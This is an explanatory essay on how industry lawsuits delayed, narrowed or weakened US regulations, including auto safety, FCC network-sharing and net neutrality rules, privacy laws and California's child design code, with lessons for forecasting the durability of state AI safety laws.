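Delaying a penalty is worth much less than delaying an expensive duty. At 5 percent interest, paying a $1 million fine two years late saves about $93,000, which wouldn't cover the cost of most appeals. A forecaster should therefore expect companies to sue for delay mainly over duties that are expensive to obey or that force them to reveal something valuable.

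Delay also makes win rates harder to interpret. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that financially strong parties may bring more hopeless appeals just to gain time. They counted those appeals as losses and did not try to measure what they called "profitable delay". A company could therefore lose most of its cases and still get the delay it wanted. A two-year delay to an AI law is long enough for a developer to replace the models that its safety plan was supposed to cover.

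### Agencies that retreat in advance

The threat of lawsuits may also lead an agency to write weaker rules in the first place. The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator. Congress created its program in 1966 to make carmakers develop safety technology they otherwise wouldn't have. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes what happened when the industry went to court.

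NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including challenges to its standards for antilock brakes and for airbags and automatic seat belts. Courts demanded real-world evidence that a technology was practical, but the agency was trying to require technologies because carmakers weren't yet using them widely. An auto safety advocate later told the Senate that, according to an industry executive, carmakers opposed even minor rules because regulators tied up in little things "never get to the big ones."

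Courts were much friendlier to recalls of defective cars. They let NHTSA order a recall if more than a trivial number of safety parts had failed, even if the agency couldn't show the cause or point to an accident. NHTSA then shifted its effort to recalls. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, while no major new safety standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. The recalls probably improved safety less than new standards would have, since a later government survey attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to vehicle failure.

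NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, but it mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so they had little reason to sue. The agency lost only one court case over its rules in this period, and it was brought by people the rule was meant to protect, who argued that the rule was too weak.

The retreat had other causes besides lawsuits. Drivers hated a device that stopped a car from starting until they buckled up, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. The Reagan administration later tried to reduce regulation generally. Mashaw and Harfst call the long lull in rulemaking after 1986 "massively over-determined", meaning that several causes could each have produced it.

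Parrillo, by contrast, thinks the carmakers later stopped suing partly because they decided around 1990 that safety helped sell cars. He also found that every rarely challenged agency he studied had sometimes imposed demanding requirements without being sued, so weak regulation can't fully explain the lack of suits.

Other researchers doubt that agencies in general have retreated. Scholars call the supposed slowdown in rulemaking "ossification" and blame it on courts, Congress and the White House. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) compared the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990, before and after 1976, when ossification supposedly began. They judged the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best", because agencies in the later period still issued many rules fairly quickly.

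*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study by the same pair, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, although the effect may reverse for proposals that have been pending a long time. Their survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), found similar results and reports that state agencies issue numerous rules.

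The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data didn't support the story of NHTSA's retreat either. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Richard Pierce replies to Yackee and Yackee that experts on many individual agencies consider ossification a serious problem, and that the experts' judgment is a better standard for deciding when rulemaking takes too long.

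The stronger reply, from Mashaw and Harfst, is that counts of rules are a poor measure of what the rules demand. An agency that issued ten rules requiring what companies already did would look productive in the data. But their evidence comes from one agency, and The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that individual case studies can't establish a general cause. The two sides partly measure different things. Court review probably doesn't stop most agencies from issuing rules, but it may discourage them from issuing the rare rule that forces companies to do something new and technically uncertain. Many ambitious AI safety requirements would do that.

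New York's new AI office, which can write rules under the RAISE Act, could face the same pressure. If it proposed a demanding reporting rule and then adopted a mild one after developers threatened to sue, there would be no court ruling to examine. A forecaster would have to compare the proposal with the final rule and read the developers' comments to see what changed and why.

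## Telecommunications rules on network sharing and net neutrality

New York's AI office will have to turn a statute into detailed rules, much as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to in 1996. Over the next three decades, telephone and internet companies repeatedly challenged two of the FCC's main policies. One was a duty to lease parts of their networks to competitors. The other was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Both policies lost most of their force, network sharing mostly through court rulings and net neutrality partly through court rulings and partly through changes of administration.

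### The duty to lease parts of the phone network

Until the 1990s, states typically let only one company sell local phone service in each area. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended those monopolies. A newcomer could hardly run its own wire to every house, so the act required the existing companies, known as incumbents, to lease parts of their networks to competitors. The most important parts were the loop, the wire from a customer's home to the company's local office, and the switch, which directs calls. A competitor that leased both, along with the lines between switches, could sell phone service without building a network.

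Congress left the choice of parts to the FCC. It told the agency to consider, "at a minimum", whether access to proprietary parts was "necessary" and whether lack of access to other parts would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. Congress didn't specify how much harm counted as impairment.

The FCC first read these words very broadly. It considered a competitor impaired if going without a part of the incumbent's network would raise the competitor's costs or lower its service quality at all, and it ignored whether the competitor could build that part itself or get it from another supplier. On that basis, it required incumbents to lease seven parts of their networks. Incumbents and state regulators sued.

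In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld almost all of the FCC's rules but threw out the list of seven network parts. Justice Scalia wrote that the FCC couldn't ignore other sources of supply, and that a trivial extra cost doesn't impair a company's ability to provide a service. In his example, a company whose yearly profits fall from 100 to 99 percent of its investment can still provide the service. Justice Souter, the only dissenter on this point, answered that people ordinarily call a ladder "necessary" for changing a light bulb even if they could stand on a chair. The Court told the FCC to find "some limiting standard, rationally related to the goals of the Act" but didn't choose one.

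Later that year the FCC decided that a competitor was impaired if, even counting other sources of supply, lack of access "materially diminishes" its ability to offer service. The FCC dropped operator services, directory assistance and some switches in the densest parts of large cities from its list, but added several kinds of high-capacity line, so the new list was hardly shorter.

The incumbents sued again, and in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the new test because new companies in almost every industry have higher costs than established ones. The FCC had to separate those ordinary costs from the ones linked to natural monopoly, where building a second facility would be wasteful. The judges also objected that the FCC had imposed nearly every duty nationwide, even in cities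 where competitors had already built their own equipment. They threw out a duty to share the part of the copper wire that carries broadband because the FCC had disregarded competition from cable companies, which had 54 percent of high-speed lines.

Eleven days earlier, in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the incumbents had lost their challenge to the FCC's method for setting lease prices. The FCC based prices on the cost of a hypothetical network built with the most efficient technology available, which was well below what the incumbents had spent. The Supreme Court upheld that method, along with rules that made incumbents combine the parts for a competitor. The loss gave the incumbents even more reason to fight over "impair", since they had to lease every part on the list at the low price.

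In 2003 the FCC tried a third definition, under which a competitor was impaired if lack of access was "likely to make entry into a market uneconomic". The agency exempted most new fiber lines to homes but kept the duty to lease switches serving homes and small businesses, mainly because of the cost of moving each customer's wire to a competitor's switch. It let state regulators remove the duty market by market, which was supposed to supply the detail the court had asked for.

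The same three judges heard the next challenge, the second *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). They held that Congress had given decisions about unbundling to the FCC, which couldn't hand them to the states. They also held that without the states' role, the nationwide finding on switches was too broad. The judges gave the FCC little time to respond, citing its "failure, after eight years, to develop lawful unbundling rules". The Justice Department opposed Supreme Court review, and the Court declined to take the case.

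The FCC's order *Unbundled Access to Network Elements* (2005) then ended incumbents' duty to lease switches at regulated prices to competitors serving homes and small businesses. Competitors had 12 months to move their existing customers and couldn't add new ones. The D.C. Circuit had asked of the 2003 definition, "Uneconomic by whom?", and the FCC now specified a reasonably efficient competitor. Incumbents still had to lease ordinary copper loops, and high-capacity lines where there was little competition. For one common type of business line, the duty ends where the local office serves at least 60,000 business lines and at least four competitors have connected their own fiber. The D.C. Circuit upheld these rules in 2006.

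The same five commissioners voted in 2003 and in December 2004, so a change of membership can't explain the FCC's retreat. Kevin Martin, a Republican, joined the two Democrats in 2003 to keep the switching duty over the Republican chairman's objection, then voted in 2004 to end it. The court ruling probably made the difference. But it wasn't the only cause, because the judges hadn't forbidden a market-by-market rule and the FCC also wanted companies to build their own networks.

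The incumbents lost in the Supreme Court on the FCC's authority, on prices and on combining network parts. In 1999 they overturned only one rule, but that rule determined what they had to lease. Their opponents were repeat players too. Michael Kellogg represented incumbents in the 1999, 2002 and 2004 cases, and Donald Verrilli represented their competitors in all three.

### What happened to competitors' lines

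Competitors served 7.5 million lines with a leased loop and switch in June 2002 and 10.2 million six months later, according to Converge Digest, a trade publication. The FCC counted 17.1 million in June 2004, the month the court's ruling took effect. The FCC's count fell to 7.1 million by the end of 2006 and to 5.5 million a year later, 68 percent below the June 2004 figure. Some lines remained because the largest incumbents still had to offer switches under another section of the act, though not at the low price.

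Competitors' total line count fell much less. It peaked at 34.1 million in June 2005, or 19.1 percent of the market, according to Converge Digest's *Mobile Surpasses Fixed Lines in US*. At the end of 2007 it was 28.7 million, or about 18 percent of a smaller market. The share served over competitors' own wires rose from 27 to 41 percent, which works out to a rise from about 9 million lines to 12 million. That fits the FCC's hope that competitors would build more of their own lines if leasing was restricted, although cable companies might have built phone networks anyway.

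The ruling doesn't explain the whole decline. Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share* attributes the general fall in phone lines mainly to mobile phones. Mergers also changed the count. The two big long-distance companies, AT&T and MCI, had been leading users of leased lines until incumbents bought them. SBC bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI in 2006. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* explains that competitors' totals were then adjusted downward. The purchases also removed the two best-funded defenders of the sharing duty. SBC took AT&T's name, so the AT&T in later cases is largely the former SBC.

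It is still uncertain whether the duty should have been kept. The judges thought forced leasing at low prices discouraged investment by both sides, but *What Did the Unbundled Network Element Platform Cost?* describes most of the debate over the leased loop and switch as "largely inconclusive".

### Net neutrality under four administrations

The 1996 act also divides communications into two classes. The FCC can require a provider of a "telecommunications service" to act as a common carrier, which must serve everyone on fair terms. The agency has much less power over an "information service". The act doesn't clearly put broadband in either class, and most of the net neutrality cases depended on how it should be classified.

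In 2008 the FCC ordered Comcast, a cable company, to stop interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The agency had no binding rule on the subject and had classified cable internet as an information service. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out the order because the FCC couldn't tie it to any power Congress had granted it.

Later that year, the FCC adopted formal rules that banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination and required providers to disclose how they manage traffic. Verizon challenged the rules. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit struck down the bans because they treated providers as common carriers, which the act forbids for an information service, but it upheld the disclosure requirement.

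In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. USTelecom, the trade association that had won the network-sharing cases in 2002 and 2004, challenged the decision. Its court filing lists AT&T, CenturyLink and three other associations alongside it in the dispute. USTelecom lost in *USTelecom v. FCC* (2016), when the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC's reading of the act.

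After the 2016 election, a new Republican majority at the FCC repealed the rules and changed the classification back. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal, again deferring to the agency. A Democratic majority restored the rules in 2024. A lottery assigned the new challenges to the Sixth Circuit, which suspended the rules before they took effect. In January 2025 that court held that broadband is an information service. The judges owed the FCC no deference because the Supreme Court had ended such deference in *Loper Bright* six months earlier.

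| FCC action | What happened | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 order against Comcast | Thrown out in 2010 | Court |
| 2010 rules | In force from November 2011 to January 2014; the disclosure duty survived | Court |
| 2015 rules | Upheld in 2016; in force from June 2015 to June 2018 | New FCC majority |
| 2024 rules | Suspended before taking effect; set aside in January 2025 | Court |

Courts ended three of the four, but their influence in the last case was smaller than the table suggests. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the 2024 rules, became FCC chairman the same month the Sixth Circuit ruled, so the FCC would probably have repealed them anyway. The ruling matters more for a future FCC that wants to bring the rules back. The advocacy groups that defended the 2024 rules chose not to seek Supreme Court review, so restoring them probably requires a new law from Congress or a different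 ruling from another court.

### State laws that survived

California passed its own net neutrality law, SB 822, in September 2018. It bans blocking, slowing and paid priority, along with some plans that exempt favored services from data limits. The Justice Department sued the day the governor signed it, and trade associations sued within days. California agreed not to enforce the law until the *Mozilla* case was over.

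The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Mozilla* helped California by striking down the part of the FCC's repeal that tried to bar states from adopting rules like the ones it had repealed. The court reasoned that an agency that says it lacks the power to regulate something generally can't use that same power to stop states from regulating it. The Justice Department dropped its suit in February 2021, after the change of administration. Two weeks later, a federal judge denied the associations a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2022, and the associations then dropped their case.

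SB 822 lost none of its text, but California didn't enforce it for 814 days, from January 1, 2019, when it was due to take effect, until March 25, 2021. No court blocked the law during that time. When enforcement began, AT&T ended a data plan across the country that was of the kind the law banned.

New York waited longer to enforce a law requiring providers to offer low-income households broadband for as little as $15 a month. A federal judge blocked it in 2021, the Second Circuit reversed in 2024, and the law took effect in January 2025.

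### Scoring the two federal policies

| Measure | Network sharing, 1996 to 2005 | Net neutrality, 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Incumbents, unchanged | All broadband providers, then none except for disclosure |
| What the duty requires | Leasing seven parts almost everywhere, then mainly copper loops, plus high-capacity lines where competition is thin | No blocking, slowing or paid priority, then only disclosure |
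| How the rule is enforced | State regulators settle disputes under FCC pricing rules, largely unchanged | FCC orders and complaints, then none against blocking or slowing |
| What penalties can be collected | Little change | FCC fines for blocking, then none |
| How long the rule was out of force | Federal pricing rules: more than two years | Conduct rules: about 3,100 days by December 2026 |

The pricing rules were out of force because the Eighth Circuit suspended them in October 1996 and then struck them down. The Supreme Court did not reverse that decision until January 1999, and state regulators set prices in the meantime. For net neutrality, litigation can explain at most the time since July 2024, when the restored rules were due to take effect. That is about 28 percent of the 3,100 days, and the 2018 repeal explains the rest.

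In 2006, incumbents still had to lease parts of their networks to competitors, but competitors could no longer lease a complete network at regulated prices. The right forecast in 1996 of whether the sharing rules would last ten years would therefore have depended on which requirement was being forecast.

### The location-data fines and the right to a jury

Companies can also challenge how an agency imposes penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, couldn't impose fines for securities fraud in in-house proceedings. The Seventh Amendment gives defendants in such cases a right to a jury.

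That same year the FCC fined four wireless carriers for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists fines of roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The carriers paid, then argued in three appeals courts that *Jarkesy* made the fines unconstitutional.

In 2025, the Fifth Circuit canceled AT&T's fine because the FCC had found the facts and set the punishment before any jury could be involved. The Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other fines, reasoning that a company that refuses to pay can get a jury trial if the Justice Department sues to collect.

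On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. The FCC has to go to court to collect its penalties, which the SEC did not. An unpaid FCC fine accrues no interest, and the agency can't hold it against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the jury right but would have refunded the carriers because they had paid believing they had to.

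The FCC won by showing that it can't collect payment on its orders without a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay until they are sued, and notes that the Justice Department might decline to sue. The FCC lost no statutory power, because it never had the power to collect by itself, but in practice it may collect less than before. Some companies will still pay to stay on good terms with the agency. The carriers told the Court that none of them wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator".

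Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime* (2026) interprets the decision as depending on whether an agency's process ultimately displaces courts and juries. A Seventh Amendment challenge therefore poses little threat to the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois AI laws, since the attorney general in each state has to sue in court. The amendment also doesn't bind state courts. But such a challenge could affect a federal AI agency if Congress let that agency collect its own fines.

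### What carries over to AI laws

The network-sharing cases lasted so long because Congress used the word "impair" without saying how much impairment was required. The FCC had to write a new definition after each loss, which the incumbents could then challenge. A law that told an agency to require "adequate" safeguards for AI models would invite the same repeated litigation. California's SB 53 is less exposed because the statute lists the ten topics a safety framework must cover and sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. The risk is higher for the reporting rules that New York's office may write, and for the Federal Trade Commission's rules if the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act passes.

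If Congress had plainly given the FCC power to regulate how broadband providers treat traffic, the agency would probably have won the net neutrality cases of 2010, 2014 and 2025. In the network-sharing cases, a precise definition of "impair" would have prevented at least some of the remands. But Congress might have chosen a narrow definition, which would have given competitors less access from the start.

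Legal authority for the FCC's net neutrality rules wouldn't have prevented their repeal in 2017, because an agency that can impose a duty can usually drop it too. A duty that Congress wrote into the statute would have survived the FCC's new majority. Forecasters of AI rules should therefore estimate the risk of a court loss separately from the risk that the next administration changes its mind. State laws may be less exposed to a change of administration if their duties are in the statute, though a state can still agree to delay enforcement, as California did with SB 822.

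Vague wording has sometimes helped regulators. The FCC won in court on lease prices in 2002 and on net neutrality in 2016 partly because judges deferred to its reading of an unclear statute. Federal agencies can no longer count on that deference, so a federal AI rule based on similar wording would probably do worse in court today than their record before 2024 suggests.

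## Privacy rules and the limits courts placed on them

Phone companies mostly fought the FCC over what it could make them do, while companies covered by privacy laws have fought over a wider range of issues. Since 1999, US courts have limited who may sue over a privacy violation, which uses of data a government may restrict, how much money a regulator can recover, and which technologies an old statute covers. Congress has not repealed any of the federal statutes involved.

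### Who may sue

Several US privacy statutes let people sue companies that violate them and collect a sum set by the statute without proving a financial loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation, plus punitive damages. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, describe the award as a kind of bounty that brings in private enforcers, because regulators have too few staff to pursue every case. They add that Congress gave consumers this right in exchange for severely limiting their privacy and defamation claims under state law.

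The standing requirement has made the right harder to use. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a people-search website, for publishing a profile that got his job, wealth and marital status wrong. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can't get into federal court by alleging a "bare procedural violation" of a statute. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which found that Robins did have a concrete injury. Although Spokeo lost that argument, the Supreme Court's ruling gave every company facing a federal privacy suit a new defense. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wasn't a party to the case, filed a brief in it, according to the Chamber's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*.

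Consumers lost much more in the next case. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. A jury found that the company had willfully broken the law and awarded about $7,300 to each of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

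In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. TransUnion had sent those 1,853 people's reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but the majority compared their unsent reports to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

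The majority reasoned that the executive branch should decide how aggressively to enforce a law, because private plaintiffs don't answer to voters. The Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2022) defends the decision on similar grounds. Solove and Citron argue that the decision usurps Congress's power to decide what counts as harm.

Justice Thomas, also dissenting, suggested that TransUnion's win might be a "pyrrhic victory". State courts can hear many federal claims and don't have to follow the federal standing rules, so the same consumers could sue there. The company couldn't then move the case to federal court. The Institute's paper includes a chapter on defending such suits in state courts, so business lawyers had evidently considered this possibility too.

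Standing was already a serious obstacle before TransUnion. *Privacy as Pretense*, by Muhawe and Bashir, found that federal courts dismissed close to 60 percent of the privacy cases they heard from 2000 to 2020 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a sufficient injury. The credit agencies' duties stayed the same throughout, and regulators could still enforce them. The loss counts only under the scorecard's third measure, how the rule is enforced.

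Only attorneys general can sue for penalties under the current state AI laws, so these cases would matter mainly if a legislature also let members of the public sue over a missing safety report. A plaintiff in federal court would then have to show that the missing report had harmed them, which would be very hard before an accident.

### What a government may restrict

Companies have also argued that using personal data is a form of speech. In 1998 the FCC required phone companies to get customers' explicit permission before using records of their calls and services to market new kinds of service to them. U.S. West, a regional phone company, said this restricted its speech to its customers. In *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), the Tenth Circuit agreed by 2–1 under the Central Hudson test. The majority said the FCC had only speculated about the harm to customers and hadn't shown that an opt-out rule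 would protect them too little. Under an opt-out rule, a company may use the data unless the customer objects, which few people do.

In 2002 the FCC adopted an opt-out rule for most of the phone companies' own marketing. Data brokers then began impersonating customers to get their phone records, and in 2007 the FCC went back to requiring explicit permission before a company could share records with outside marketing partners. The D.C. Circuit upheld that rule in 2009, so the FCC, with better evidence of harm, regained part of what it had lost ten years earlier.

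*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) shows how much a company can gain by suing in several states. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drugmakers' sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches. New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont restricted the practice, and IMS Health and other data companies challenged all three laws. They lost in the First Circuit over New Hampshire's law in 2008 and Maine's in 2010, but won in the Second Circuit over Vermont's. The Supreme Court took Vermont's case to resolve the disagreement and struck the law down 6–3, so the companies prevailed despite their two earlier losses.

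Vermont lost largely because of the exceptions in its law. Researchers and insurers could still use the records but drug marketers couldn't, so the majority concluded that the state was disfavoring particular speakers and a particular message. The Court said that a privacy law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances would have been a different case. Justice Breyer's dissent warned that applying strict speech rules to ordinary commercial regulation could endanger much of it.

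So far that warning has proved too pessimistic. In 2020 a federal judge refused to strike down a Maine law that made internet providers get explicit permission before using customers' data, much like the FCC rule that a court overturned in 1999. The trade associations that had sued dropped their case in 2022.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act has fared worse in court. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022 to protect people under 18 on any online service they are likely to use. It required companies to set strong privacy defaults, estimate users' ages or give everyone a child's protections, and write reports on how their products might harm children. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued that December. In September 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole act.

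In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the block on the reports, which it said forced companies to give opinions about harmful content. It lifted most of the rest of the block because the trial judge hadn't examined the law's full range of applications, as the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision now required. The state then agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement (Holland & Knight, 2026). NetChoice argued more broadly that a company can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without looking at the content. The trial judge agreed and blocked the whole act again in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

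The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifted most of that second block. The act might cover a ride service or payment app simply because many children use it, whatever content it carries, and NetChoice hadn't produced evidence about such companies. NetChoice could have asked for relief for particular members, but it devoted only one sentence of its motion to those as-applied claims.

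The court did continue to block the act's limits on using children's data and on "dark patterns", which are interfaces designed to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Those provisions used terms the act never defined. A company couldn't tell whether "materially detrimental" to a child included lost sleep or hurt feelings. Family courts apply the phrase "best interests" to one child at a time, using detailed evidence, but a website would have to apply it to all children in advance.

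| Part of the Design Code | After the August 2024 ruling | After the March 2026 ruling took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on risks to children | Blocked as compelled speech | Blocked |
| 90 days to fix a violation before a penalty | Blocked along with the reports | Blocked |
| Limits on data use and dark patterns | Block lifted, then reimposed in March 2025 | Blocked as vague |
| Age estimation | Block lifted, then reimposed in March 2025 | In force |
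| Privacy defaults, clear notices, tracking signals, location limits | Block lifted, then reimposed in March 2025 | In force |

Both sides could describe the 2026 ruling as a win. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) lists nine duties that took effect on April 3, 2026, including several that NetChoice had not challenged individually. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Ninth Circuit Allows Key Provisions of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* gives the original start date as July 1, 2024, so the surviving duties took effect 641 days late.

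The act gave businesses 90 days to fix violations, but its wording tied this period to the risk reports, so blocking the reports also blocked the period. The trial judge then decided that the legislature wouldn't have passed the act without this concession and that the rest of the act had to be blocked too. The Ninth Circuit found too little evidence for that view of the legislature's intent and told the judge to reconsider. The rest of the act could therefore still be blocked if the judge finds it can't be severed from the invalid parts, even if every remaining duty is constitutional.

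The courts were probably right to block some of California's provisions. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the 2024 ruling because the blocked provisions made companies censor "harmful" content. The vague provisions may be easier to save. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that California could delete the undefined phrases and keep the limits on data use. Newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit those phrases. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, also treats the rulings as guidance for drafters, though she had filed a brief supporting the act and so has a reason to read them optimistically.

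### What a regulator can recover and what a statute covers

A regulator can lose the power to take money from a company even while keeping its full authority over that company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, used one section of its statute for about four decades to make companies give up money they had gained by deceiving people. That section mentions only injunctions, but lower courts had long read it to allow repayment as well.

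In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency recover money for consumers. The ruling favored Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom the FTC accused of misleading borrowers and who had been ordered to repay $1.27 billion. In the five years before the decision, the FTC had used the section to return about $11 billion to consumers. The agency can still seek money in other ways, but it usually has to show that a company broke a specific rule or an earlier order, or complete an administrative case first. A company that deceives consumers about privacy for the first time may therefore have to promise to stop but owe no money.

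Because the decision concerned only the meaning of a statute, Congress could have reversed it with a short amendment. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a loss will be temporary just because a legislature can reverse it.

*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) narrowed a statute in a similar way. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", and lets recipients collect $500 to $1,500 for each violation. Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account he had never had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a dialing system counts only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. It objected that the broader reading would have covered virtually every smartphone. Modern systems mostly call numbers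 from stored lists, so most of them fell outside the restriction.

In 2021, Florida filled the gap left by a federal ruling with its own law, which let people sue over unwanted sales calls if a machine did the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Many lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the legislature narrowed the law by changing "or" to "and", which excluded many common systems.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) affected a different safeguard, the ability to rely on an agency's reading of the law. McLaughlin sued over unsolicited advertising faxes. The FCC had said in 2019 that the statute didn't cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that reading as binding. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view only respectful consideration.

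The plaintiff was the immediate winner, so the ruling wasn't simply a gain for business. But neither side can now treat an FCC interpretation as settled, even years after the deadline for challenging it. About a month later, a federal judge in Illinois held that one of the act's private rights to sue over unwanted "calls" didn't cover text messages, and a federal judge in Oregon held that it did.

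### Compliance on paper

A legal duty can also weaken without a major court defeat, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman found in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, training and complaint procedures. These spread because they looked responsible and reduced legal risk, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges began to accept them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because the companies a law regulates end up shaping its meaning.

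*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' antidiscrimination policies without checking whether they worked. The Supreme Court formally adopted part of this practice in 1998, when it ruled that employers can defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care, usually with a policy and a complaint procedure, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use them.

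Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use broad terms such as "reasonable" security and "privacy by design". Companies turn these terms into forms, checklists and impact assessments, and software vendors sell tools for completing them. An engineer may then treat privacy as a form for the legal department to sign, while the product keeps collecting the same data. If a regulator later accepts the paperwork as proof of compliance, the company only has to document an effort to protect users.

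A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have outside assessors check its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC didn't accept the assessment as proof of compliance, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

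Waldman's evidence comes largely from interviews and company practices, so it shows what companies do better than it shows that courts have adopted those practices as the law's meaning. Some evidence also points against the gloomy reading. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and found that vague standards could strengthen privacy work where regulators were active. Companies couldn't be sure that a checklist would satisfy the regulator, so their privacy officers gained influence over products.

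Forecasters can look for this kind of erosion by checking whether courts and regulators ask what a policy achieved or only whether it exists. The risk is obvious for SB 53, because AI developers write their own safety frameworks and could comply by promising little. The law has had that weakness since enactment, so erosion would mean an official or judge coming to accept a framework vaguer than the statute's ten topics call for.

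### The Illinois biometric law

In Illinois, repeated litigation made a privacy rule much stronger, at least for a while. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

Six Flags, a theme park, took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the consent required by Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and his mother sued. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that she didn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Federal standing rules don't bind Illinois courts, so the *Spokeo* decision couldn't block such suits there. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under the act over its face-recognition feature.

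The Illinois Supreme Court went even further in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). The restaurant chain had employees scan their fingerprints to access their pay records and work computers, and the court held 4–3 that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. The majority noted that trial judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify the law.

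In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same biometric data by the same method. Under that limit, damages for a negligent violation affecting 9,500 workers would total $9.5 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

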